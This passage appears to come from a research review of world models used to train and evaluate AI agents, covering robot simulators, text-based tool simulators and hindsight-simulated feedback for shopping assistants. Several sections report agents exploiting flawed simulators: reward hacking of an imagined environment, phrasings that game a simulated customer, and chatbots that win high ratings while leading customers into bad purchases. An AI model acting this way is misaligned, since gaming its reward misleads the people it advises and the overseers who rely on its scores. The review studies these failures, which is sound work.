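This is possible because the accuracy test averages over everything the model predicts, and most of that may not matter to the decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) works out a case in which the best-fitting model always chooses wrongly. One program succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. Each run also has ten details that don't affect success, and each detail occurs 10% of the time with the first program and 90% with the second. The model is so simple that it has only one number per program to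 predict all eleven things. The best fit is their average:

(0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.16 for the first program

(0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85 for the second

The model therefore picks the second program every time. If it were fitted to success alone, it would pick the first.

The mismatch also appears in real models, which have far more parameters. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) took a published world model that predicts a compressed code of the next image and trained it for five more passes through its data, in three separate runs. On a simulated block-pushing task, the first pass cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four passes cut the error by a further 11%, but success stayed about the same. Across the 15 checkpoints saved from the first pass onward, the correlation between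 error and success was −0.01.

For starting positions where training data were sparse, success also stopped improving after the first pass. It began at 80% there, so the task was not simply too easy. On a simulated navigation task, success fell by 0.7 percentage points when error was cut by 93%. But the evaluation could not detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so it might have missed a slow improvement.

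*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that, in a simulated lunar-landing game, a planner's return may rise, peak and then collapse while the model's predictions keep improving. *DRILL* (2026) describes world models trained to improve the policy that learns from them rather than to predict pixels. Across five simulators, the policies succeeded more often even though the models' pixel errors were larger.

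Accuracy tests sometimes miss errors that matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies language models that write the rules of a game as a program. The program can pass a check on sampled moves and still lose at play because it gets a rare rule wrong and that rule never came up in the sample.

### What a model has to get right

If a model does not need to predict everything well, developers need to know what it can safely ignore. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that planners repeat, called the Bellman update:

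T_π v(s) = average of [r + γ·v(s′)]

In state s, a policy π chooses an action, which brings a reward r and leads to a next state s′. A function v estimates the value of each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of such functions if, for every state and every combination of policy and function, both models give the same expected value of r plus the discounted v(s′). As policies or functions are added, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model remains.

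*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) develops a later version of value equivalence, which requires only that the model give each policy in a chosen set its true value from every state. The model can be wrong about anything that does not affect value, such as the background of an image. Even when the set contains every policy, many different models can meet this condition, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in reality.

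Value equivalence helps most when a model is too small to represent everything. In the 2020 experiments, on simple simulated tasks such as moving between four rooms or catching a falling object, small models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained by maximum likelihood. The advantage was largest for the most restricted models.

However, the guarantee holds only if the set includes all the relevant policies. Grimm and colleagues point out that if the set omits just one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the model's best plan can be a bad one. The small fishery's model has a related problem. Starting from a full stock, it correctly values every fixed yearly catch up to 70 tonnes, but its best plan is still to catch all 100.

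MuZero is the best-known agent whose training resembles value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested its models on a cart-and-pole task, a lunar-landing task and the Atari game Breakout. The models' value estimates became less accurate as the policy being evaluated diverged from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favours actions to which its trained policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

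A value-equivalent model also depends on the reward used to train it. If a fishery's managers later decide that fish left in the sea should count, a model trained with landed tonnes as its only reward may lack the information they need.

### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

The most detailed test of how prediction relates to policy quality is *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026), which examined the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The simulator predicts 45 numbers, including the robot's speed and joint angles, 50 times per simulated second. In policy training it usually runs for 100 steps, or two seconds.

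The original team had released a trained model, some code and 200 seconds of recorded walking. Singh rebuilt the model from the code and trained new versions on the recordings, mostly on a 2017 laptop. The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground, and nothing ran on a physical robot. Singh built a simulation of ANYmal D in the physics engine MuJoCo and used it as the real environment for testing policies. The original team's walking policy fell in only one of 80 episodes there, so a policy that works elsewhere can also work in this simulation.

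#### Checks that reversed over longer rollouts

The original team trains its model on the model's own eight-step predictions. Singh compared this with teacher forcing, in which every training prediction starts from the true previous state. Singh also tested compressed models with the smallest 30% of their weights set to zero. The table shows how each choice performed at different forecast lengths. "Skill" means a model's advantage over a forecast of no change.

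| Measure | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, divided by error with rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept after removing 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

A developer who checked predictions only one step ahead would have chosen teacher forcing and might have accepted the compressed model. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, teacher forcing was worse on all ten recorded episodes, and the compressed model was worse than predicting no change. A short round of further training repaired the compressed model.

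Among 57 models, those with the lowest one-step error tended to have the highest 100-step error. The cause is familiar, since a model trained only on true states does not learn to correct its own errors. Small errors grew over the rollout in models trained one or two steps ahead, but shrank in models trained on eight or more of their own steps.

#### Uncertainty with the right order and the wrong size

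The released model makes five predictions at each step, and policy training applies an uncertainty penalty when they disagree. After 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of +0.90 with the actual error, where +1 would be a perfect ranking. But the disagreement was far too small for the size of the error. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with about 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

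The five predictors' disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100. A developer could correct a constant shortfall by making the penalty stronger, but no single strength can correct one that grows during the rollout. The disagreement is too small partly because the predictors share most of their network, and partly because the program feeds their average back to all of them, which prevents their differences from building up. The shortfall may be larger on new recordings, since the released model may have trained on the ones used in this test.

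#### Policies that walked only in imagination

Singh next trained policies inside the simulators and ran them in MuJoCo. In a first trial, the policy with the lowest imagined return was the only one that could walk. It was trained in the released model, had an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. Policies from three rebuilt simulators had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and fell in every episode.

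Much of this failure arose because the recordings contain no falls. The part of the model that predicts falls had no examples to learn from, and at most 0.2% of the policies' imagined episodes ended in a fall. The policies were exploiting a simulator that had not learned to predict falls, and they moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original team's policy.

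Singh then rebuilt the simulator with five predictors and the uncertainty penalty, again using the recordings without falls. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every episode.

More varied data did not solve the problem either. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, including noisy movements and the behaviour of weak policies, and trained new simulators on them. The simulator trained longest predicted MuJoCo better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the original team's policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released model. Policies trained in a version that had half as much training did not walk. Singh blames part of this on weighting the predicted quantities badly and training the new simulators for too short a time.

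#### Eighteen copies with better short-range predictions

The last experiment avoided those mistakes by making small changes to the released model itself. Singh trained copies of it on MuJoCo data for 5 to 320 more optimisation steps, then trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies. A walking score measured how well each policy followed commands in MuJoCo without falling. The original team's policy scored 0.942 and standing still scored 0.069. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

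All 18 copies predicted MuJoCo better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of further training were enough to make every tested copy fail. Singh also found that a developer choosing by short-range error would have picked a failing copy, because the three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

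Only two copies had a lower 100-step error than the released model, so most had become worse at longer range. Singh does not know why the policies stopped walking. One untested possibility is that further training made the five predictors disagree more, so the uncertainty penalty made walking less rewarding to learn.

The policies were also far from fully trained, because the laptop limited each one to 500 updates. Even the two policies trained with the unchanged released model scored only about 0.6 and fell in roughly a third of episodes.

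### Running a known good policy inside the simulator

The best check in the audit was to take a policy that already walks in the real environment and run it inside each simulator. Singh did this with the original team's policy, measuring how well it followed its commands and how much the five predictors disagreed. Both measures ranked the released model and its 18 copies in roughly the same order as the walking scores of their own policies, with rank correlations of about 0.8. Singh also replayed recorded commands to measure prediction errors one and eight steps ahead, but these errors ranked the simulators partly in reverse.

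But this result was secondary. Singh had written down the main questions and the rules for answering them before training these policies, and none of the main tests was conclusive. The first was whether 100-step error ranks the simulators by walking score, and the correlation was +0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to +0.65). The other two were whether checks that need no recordings of the future do better than short-range error. One check measures how fast a simulator amplifies small errors, and the other measures whether its predicted joint angles match its predicted joint speeds. Both intervals included zero. Three earlier tests, on the released model and eight compressed copies, had also been inconclusive.

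Singh gives several reasons for caution about the successful check:

- The experiment concentrated on copies near the point where policies stop walking, so the 19 simulators are not a random sample and the intervals are too narrow.
- Short-range error ranked the simulators partly backwards, which makes any check compared with it look better.
- The check may only measure how far a copy has moved from the released model. That distance could separately affect both the known policy and the newly trained ones.
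- All 19 simulators come from the same released model, so the check may not work on simulators built in another way.

This check also requires a good policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have. And a good policy tests the model only in the situations that policy leads to, so the small fishery's faulty model would pass if the policy were to catch 50 tonnes a year.

### Judging a world model by the decisions it supports

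Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that researchers often make claims their measurements don't support. A study may show, for instance, that a model makes realistic videos and then present it as a tool for improving robots. They propose that developers first state a "decision contract", which specifies the tasks, the kinds of policy, the available actions, the horizon and the model's intended use, and then provide evidence that matches that use.

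They sort this evidence into eight levels. The right-hand column of the table shows where the checks in Singh's audit fit.

| Level | Question | Checks in the ANYmal audit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Visual plausibility | Does the output look real? | None, since the model predicts no images |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Does it match held-out recordings? | Errors from 1 to 368 steps ahead |
| L2 Semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | None |
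| L3 Physical plausibility | Does it obey basic physics? | Joint angles compared with joint speeds |
| L4 Action controllability | Do different actions change the outcome correctly? | No direct test |
| L5 Reward and outcome | Does it predict success and value correctly? | Imagined and actual falls; the known good policy |
| L6 Policy ranking | Does it put fixed policies in the right order? | None |
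| L7 Policy optimisation | Does using it lead to better decisions? | Policies trained inside it and run in MuJoCo |

The check with the known good policy uses one policy to rank simulators, so it does not reach L6, which concerns whether one simulator can rank several policies. The robot studies that found high correlations between simulated and real scores provide evidence at L6. For a model used to train policies, Yu and colleagues consider this weaker than evidence at L7, because an optimiser can find situations that none of the fixed policies reached.

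For L7 they recommend reporting two numbers. The first is how much the optimised policy improves on a baseline in the real environment. The second, the exploitability gap, is the optimised policy's value in the model minus its value in reality:

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

Over ten years, the fishery model's best plan would land 1,000 tonnes in the model but only 100 in the sea, a gap of 900 tonnes. They also ask developers to check whether a model's uncertainty is well calibrated, as Singh did. If a benchmark needs a single score, they suggest giving a model zero unless it passes at L4, L5 and L6, so that attractive videos cannot make up for wrongly predicted consequences.

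The levels are not a strict sequence, since a model that predicts compressed codes may produce no images and still be useful for planning. Success at L7 can also come from a good reward model or optimiser instead of a good world model, so Yu and colleagues want to see results from L4 to L6 as well. They accept that a lower-level measure can be a good substitute if it has been shown to track real performance. In the ANYmal audit, short-range error did not track real performance.

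The proposal is hardest to apply where real results are slow. L4 ideally requires trying different actions from exactly the same starting state, which few real environments allow. L7 requires running the optimised policy and waiting for its consequences. Yu and colleagues allow a trusted simulator to replace the real environment, as MuJoCo did in the audit, but then someone has to establish that the second simulator is trustworthy.

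## Language models as simulators of consequences

Many AI agents work entirely with text. They type commands, call software tools and click through web pages that a program has converted into text. A language model can simulate such an agent's surroundings by predicting what the computer would send back. Developers can then test the agent on simulated versions of systems that they cannot copy, such as another company's internal software, or that they do not want it to damage.

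### Predicting what comes back

A text world model takes a description of the environment (d), the history so far (h) and the agent's latest action (a), and generates the next response (ô):

ô_(t+1) ~ p(· | d, h_t, a_t)

The predicted response is then added to the history, as in any other rollout. Some models also predict whether the agent has completed its task, so the same network produces both the forecast and the score.

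A computer's response to an action often leaves out the change that matters. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt. The computer may print nothing, but if the agent tries to open the file many turns later, it should get an error. A simulator that only writes plausible text might show the file's contents instead.

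Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well language models predict the next response from five text environments. All five were software, including a household game (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), an adventure game (TextWorld) and a mock online shop (WebShop). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the true response exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small model after fine-tuning |
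|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench (web tools) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The small model was Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from 40,000 recorded runs of each game and 70,000 of the shop. Exact matching understates its accuracy in TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state. In the three games, accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 runs, but for web tools it was still rising at 160,000 examples.

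The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites an earlier test on text games in which prompted models had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen in the environment on their own. Both matter for predicting long-run consequences because, for example, a manager setting fishing quotas has to calculate how much the fish stock will grow or shrink between decisions.

### Replaying simulated successes

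If errors were independent, a model with 98.6% accuracy per step would get all 30 steps of a run right only about 66% of the time, though many of its errors might be harmless. Li and colleagues therefore tested whole runs. An agent worked on a task inside the simulator, and a program replayed its actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment.

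Long and colleagues ran the same test on a simulator given only a prompt and on their own system, Trace2Env, which looks things up in a rulebook. The table's first four rows show Li and colleagues' averages over seven agents, and the other four show Long and colleagues' results.

| Simulator and environment | Success in reality | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
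| Fine-tuned, ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned, SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned, TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned, WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |
| Prompt only, ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Prompt only, SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Rulebook, ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| Rulebook, SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

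With only a prompt, the agent succeeded in 97% of simulated ALFWorld tasks, but just 3% of those runs worked when replayed in ALFWorld itself. In one failed run, the agent used the command "put" to place a box of tissues. ALFWorld does not support that command, so nothing should have happened, but the simulator reported that the box was in place, and the rest of the run was consistent with that error. Most household tasks involve putting something somewhere, so one such error in the simulator's rules could account for many of the failures.

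Replay is a harsh test because the agent cannot adapt. In the real game, it would see that "put" had failed and try something else, which is presumably how it solved 93% of the tasks there. Its simulated success rate was 97%, so anyone who compared only the success rates would have thought the simulator was accurate.

Trace2Env corrected the tissue-box error without training the language model further. Before the simulation, a language model turns recorded runs (40 for ALFWorld) into a rulebook that lists the possible actions, the rules they seem to follow and examples of real responses. During the simulation, another language model looks up the relevant entries and proposes a response and any changes to the state. An ordinary program checks those changes against the rulebook before recording them. In the tissue-box case, the simulator now reported that nothing had happened. The agent asked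 for help, learned that the right command was "move" and finished the task.

WebShop is harder to simulate because a search can return many different products, which the simulator has to generate. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This requires access to the real shop's search engine, but not to its checkout.

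The ratio also depends on the agent. In WebShop it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The simulator had learned from runs by GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues think that weaker agents reach situations those runs don't cover. In SciWorld, they trained one simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. With the second simulator, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four agents, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude, which was.

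Errors can also accumulate as a run gets longer. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) measured how often simulated states passed automatic checks. For an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, the rate fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. For a masked diffusion model, it fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, so if a delivery date is already fixed, it can fill in an earlier depot stop that fits the date. Deshpande describes the drift as bounded and does not argue that diffusion solves the problem over long runs.

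### Whether the agent would decide the same way

A consistency ratio near 1 can hide large errors, because the replayed successes may be on different tasks from the ones the agent solves in reality. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, ran a small agent, Qwen3-8B, on 200 WebShop tasks using Li and colleagues' simulator. The agent solved 29 tasks in the real shop, and 24 of its simulated runs succeeded when replayed, for a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks were in both groups. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real shop that are also solved on replay, which here is 10/29, or 0.34.

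They also showed why similarity to the correct text is a poor training goal. They took a correct shop page and removed either some irrelevant products or the one the agent needed. The page without the irrelevant products scored 0.80 on a standard measure of word overlap, while the page without the needed product scored 0.96, because removing one product changes fewer words. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also chose the page without the needed product.

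Their alternative is *behaviour consistency*, which means that an agent should choose its next action with the same probabilities after the predicted response as after the real one. For training, they approximate this with a single recorded action:

R = −|ℓ(a | predicted response) − ℓ(a | real response)|

Here a is the action that came next in the recorded run, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference agent gives that action. Suppose the action is a single token, such as a click on the right product, and the reference agent gives it a probability of 80% on the real page but 10% on the predicted one. The program converts R into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A predicted page that made the right choice more obvious than it is on the real page would also get a lower score.

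This training raised Qwen3-8B's pairwise ratio in WebShop from 0.34 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.76 to 0.84, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Exact-match accuracy stayed at about 79%, so a one-step test would not have shown the improvement.

The clearest benefit of behaviour-consistency training was in judging weak agents. The smallest agent solved none of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game, but the original simulator showed it solving 85. After the training, the number fell to 19. The original simulator had already ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so its main fault was greatly overrating the weak ones.

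As a standard for judging consequences, behaviour consistency can miss outcomes that don't affect what the reference agent does. If the agent would ignore a hidden fee, a simulator that leaves out the fee loses no points, although the customer still pays it.

### Imagining a result before acting

An agent can also use a text world model to choose its next action. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early system of this kind. WebDreamer uses a language model to predict the result of each of several possible actions on a web page, then carries out the most promising one. On three benchmarks it did better than agents that only reacted to the current page. It was also competitive with tree search, which tries actions on the live site and then backtracks, and was four to five times as efficient. Backtracking is often impractical on real websites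 because an agent cannot easily take back an order or a sent message.

Looking ahead also helped in later tests. Huang and colleagues had agents compare five candidate actions before each step in WebShop. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 24% with Li and colleagues' simulator and to 25.5% with the behaviour-trained simulator, a difference of only three tasks between the two simulators.

Li and colleagues used simulation only before checkout, which ends a WebShop task and can't be undone. The agent bought a product only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. All seven agents improved, but more checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's later behaviour and moves it away from the situations the simulator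 was trained on. The optimiser's curse may also contribute, since each check is another chance for a mistaken approval.

In these experiments, the researchers decided when the agent would simulate. When agents decide for themselves, they often use a simulator poorly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that read text and images an exact copy of the environment as a simulator, so they could try an action before taking it. The environments were two grid puzzles, a simulated household and a simulated robot arm. Averaged over these tasks, six models did worse with the simulator than without it, one did the same, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by only one or two percentage points.

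Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator in only 7% of tasks and GPT-5 in 21%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

The agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulator's output. In separate questions about images, where the simulator was a video model, they tended to test only the answer they already favoured. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them, much as WebDreamer does. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, since the strongest one tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

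### Training on invented responses

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) presents a method for training agents on tool responses generated by a language model, so that the agents can practise without access to the real tools.

The largest such simulator is Qwen-AgentWorld, from Alibaba's Qwen team. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions and covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and Android phones (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). On the team's own benchmark, an AI judge compares each prediction with the real response. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Every model scored lowest on web search, where the best score was 37.8.

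Training in this simulator nevertheless improved agents' performance outside it. An agent that practised on 4,000 simulated office and computing tasks raised its score on one outside benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. The same training with a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator produced a score of 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

Simulated practice even worked for web search, where agents trained on simulated searches scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. The developers had instructed the simulator to make the task harder, for instance by leaving answers out of the search results so that the agent had to keep looking. Training also worked in fictional worlds. A simulator can therefore teach an agent to search persistently even if the facts it returns are false, but those facts need to be right when someone uses it to predict what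 a particular action will lead to.

Deshpande obtained similar gains with smaller agents. A 1.2-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 5.7% to 53.6%, although the simulator had not been trained on that game. Agents trained with the diffusion simulator beat those trained with an ordinary language model by an average of 5.3 percentage points, perhaps because the diffusion simulator's responses were more varied. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and the agent learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. This happened in 35% of cases with the diffusion simulator and 47% with the ordinary one.

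A different approach trains the agent itself to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the agent acts in the real environment and earns a reward if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the actual response. Adding this step before ordinary training on task success raised the agent's final success rate in ALFWorld by 6.9 points over ordinary training alone. An invented response cannot earn the agent a reward, because each prediction is compared with the environment's actual response.

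### A simulated customer that became too predictable

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a measured case in which an agent seems to have exploited a language model used as a simulator. The agent learned customer service by talking to a customer played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the customer was simulated. The agent's tools changed a working database, and the agent succeeded if the database ended up in the correct state.

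The researchers trained one agent with a customer whose replies were nearly deterministic (temperature 0.1) and another with a more varied customer (temperature 1.0). The first agent earned higher rewards and learned faster. The researchers then tested both agents with customers played by a different model, GPT-4.1. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, although it stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

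The researchers attribute this to the agent learning phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from one particular model. The scores fit this explanation but don't show what the phrasings were. As in the imagined version of Doom, more randomness helped, and the training scores did not reveal the problem. The test customer was also a language model, so the experiment does not show how either agent would do with people.

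*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tried to check for exploitation more directly. It trained a language model to write plans that score points under a set of rules, while a second model, acting as the simulator, decided which actions each plan amounted to. The researchers then showed the planning model 441 pairs of plans, each with one plan that had scored points and one that had not. The model could not reliably tell which plan would score higher, and the researchers take this as evidence that it was not simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. This evidence is weak because training can give a model habits that it cannot recognise when asked, and the Doom policy exploited its simulator even though it could not answer questions at all.

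For simulated tools, the danger is still mostly inferred from other world models. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, warn that invented facts, contradictions and unnoticed changes of state can corrupt an agent's rewards, and Deshpande leaves reward hacking to future work. Agents trained in simulators have improved outside them, which shows that this kind of training can work, but these results don't show what would happen if an agent optimised against the same simulator for much longer.

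### What simulated tools leave out

A simulator can predict normal responses accurately and still leave out problems that occur in real use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the differences between practice and real use into four groups: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what happens next and what counts as success. Real tools time out, return half an answer or fail once and then work. Several may have similar names, and some charge hidden fees. An agent that has practised only with free tools that always work has had no reason to learn to retry a failed request or look for a cheaper option.

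The users' language can also greatly affect an agent's error rate. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents received requests in several languages but had to fill in tool settings in a fixed format, usually English. GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% for English requests and 28.5% for Chinese ones. For the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied a Chinese word into a field that accepted only English. A simulator that accepted the Chinese word would have counted these failures as successes.

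Liu and colleagues recommend borrowing domain randomisation from robotics by adding typing errors, timeouts and misleading tools to the agent's practice. This is easy when a language model is the simulator, because developers can describe the fault they want in a sentence. For instance, they can instruct Qwen-AgentWorld to produce occasional errors or to simulate an installation that runs out of disk space.

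## Simulating what happens to people and societies

An AI assistant affects the world mostly through the people it advises. When it recommends a laptop, a course or a loan, the consequences depend on what the person does next. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The ratings usually come right after the conversation, before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

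In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a simulator predicts what happens after a person acts on an assistant's advice, and the rater sees this predicted outcome before judging the assistant. An assistant that talks a customer into a bad purchase should then receive less reward for it.

### Foresight and hindsight

A person's utility here is the return over the N steps that follow the conversation, with rewards that depend on the person's own preferences. Let EU(s, z) be the average utility if the world is in state s and the person is in state of mind z when the conversation ends. Liang and colleagues then define two values:

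Foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states the *person* considers likely, given z

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states the *simulator* considers likely

The person's state of mind affects both values because it affects what the person does next. It also affects the foresight value through the person's beliefs about the world, which the assistant can change.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A purchase is worth 1 if the television has it and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is −0.4. If the assistant falsely says that the model has 8K, the customer's estimate might rise to 90% and the foresight value to 0.8. If the simulator has the information that the model lacks 8K, the hindsight value of buying it is −1 whatever the assistant said.

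### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product. Each scenario offered three options, described by a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot could see the full product table, but the customer had to ask it for information. The customer needed one particular feature, and in some scenarios also wanted the lowest price.

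The true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $950 when a suitable dishwasher cost $770 would score 0.81.

During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played a customer, simulated the outcome and then chose the better of two shops' chatbots. In the main experiment, the simulated customer learned only whether the purchased product had the required feature. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller models as chatbots. When one of these, Llama-2-7B, was trained on immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but its true utility was higher,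 at 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, half with each version. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep the product.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
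| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The results show that hindsight training improved the advice. They do not show how well people judge advice from a predicted outcome, because the participants learned the true features of their purchases, not simulated ones.

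### A simulator that never hears the sales talk

The central argument for the method is that the simulator has no access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues accept that the simulator may be inaccurate, but argue that its errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. This argument holds for lies, because telling the customer that the television has 8K does not make the simulator treat it as having 8K.

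But the assistant still influences what the customer buys, and the purchase is an input to the simulator. Suppose phone A lasts four years and phone B lasts two, but the simulator predicts five years for phone B because it learned from reviews people wrote in their first week with the phone. An assistant that recommends phone B will get better hindsight ratings than one that recommends phone A, even if everything it says about both phones is true. Training would then make the assistant recommend phone B more often. This is model exploitation in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, because the simulator ranks the two recommendations in the wrong order.

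Raters consider both the conversation and the simulated outcome, so a charming assistant may still get some credit for its charm. An assistant can also benefit from what the simulated outcome leaves out. In one case that Liang and colleagues report, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot presented the $950 one as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. A simulated outcome would have shown that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper machine had them too.

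The simulator had few chances to overrate anything in this experiment, because the outcome was a single purchase and the correct answer was already in the product table. When Llama-2-7B served as its own, less accurate simulator, true utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. That is encouraging, but no such table exists for how a degree will affect a student's career. The researchers also tested the method on advice about online courses, but each course was again described by a list of eight features, such as whether it included a certificate.

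Capturing slow effects also requires simulating a long outcome. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting the outcome off after N steps can change the difference in utility between two assistants by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this bound falls to 1% after about 460 steps. The proof assumes the outcome is real, so it does not account for the errors a simulator would make over those steps.

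### Lending rules that change the borrowers

One television purchase hardly affects anyone else, but a bank's lending decisions gradually change the people who apply to it. Borrowers who repay get better credit scores and borrowers who default get worse ones. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated this process to find out whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group leave it better off. They compared three kinds of bank:

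- One maximises profit.
- One follows demographic parity, which means lending to the same share of each group.
- One follows equality of opportunity, which means lending to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

In the simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the average change is 75ρ − 150(1−ρ), which is positive if ρ is above 67%. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at ρ = 80%. Lending to people with a repayment probability between 67% and 80% therefore raises their scores on average but loses the bank money. Lending to people below 67% lowers their scores and loses the bank money on average.

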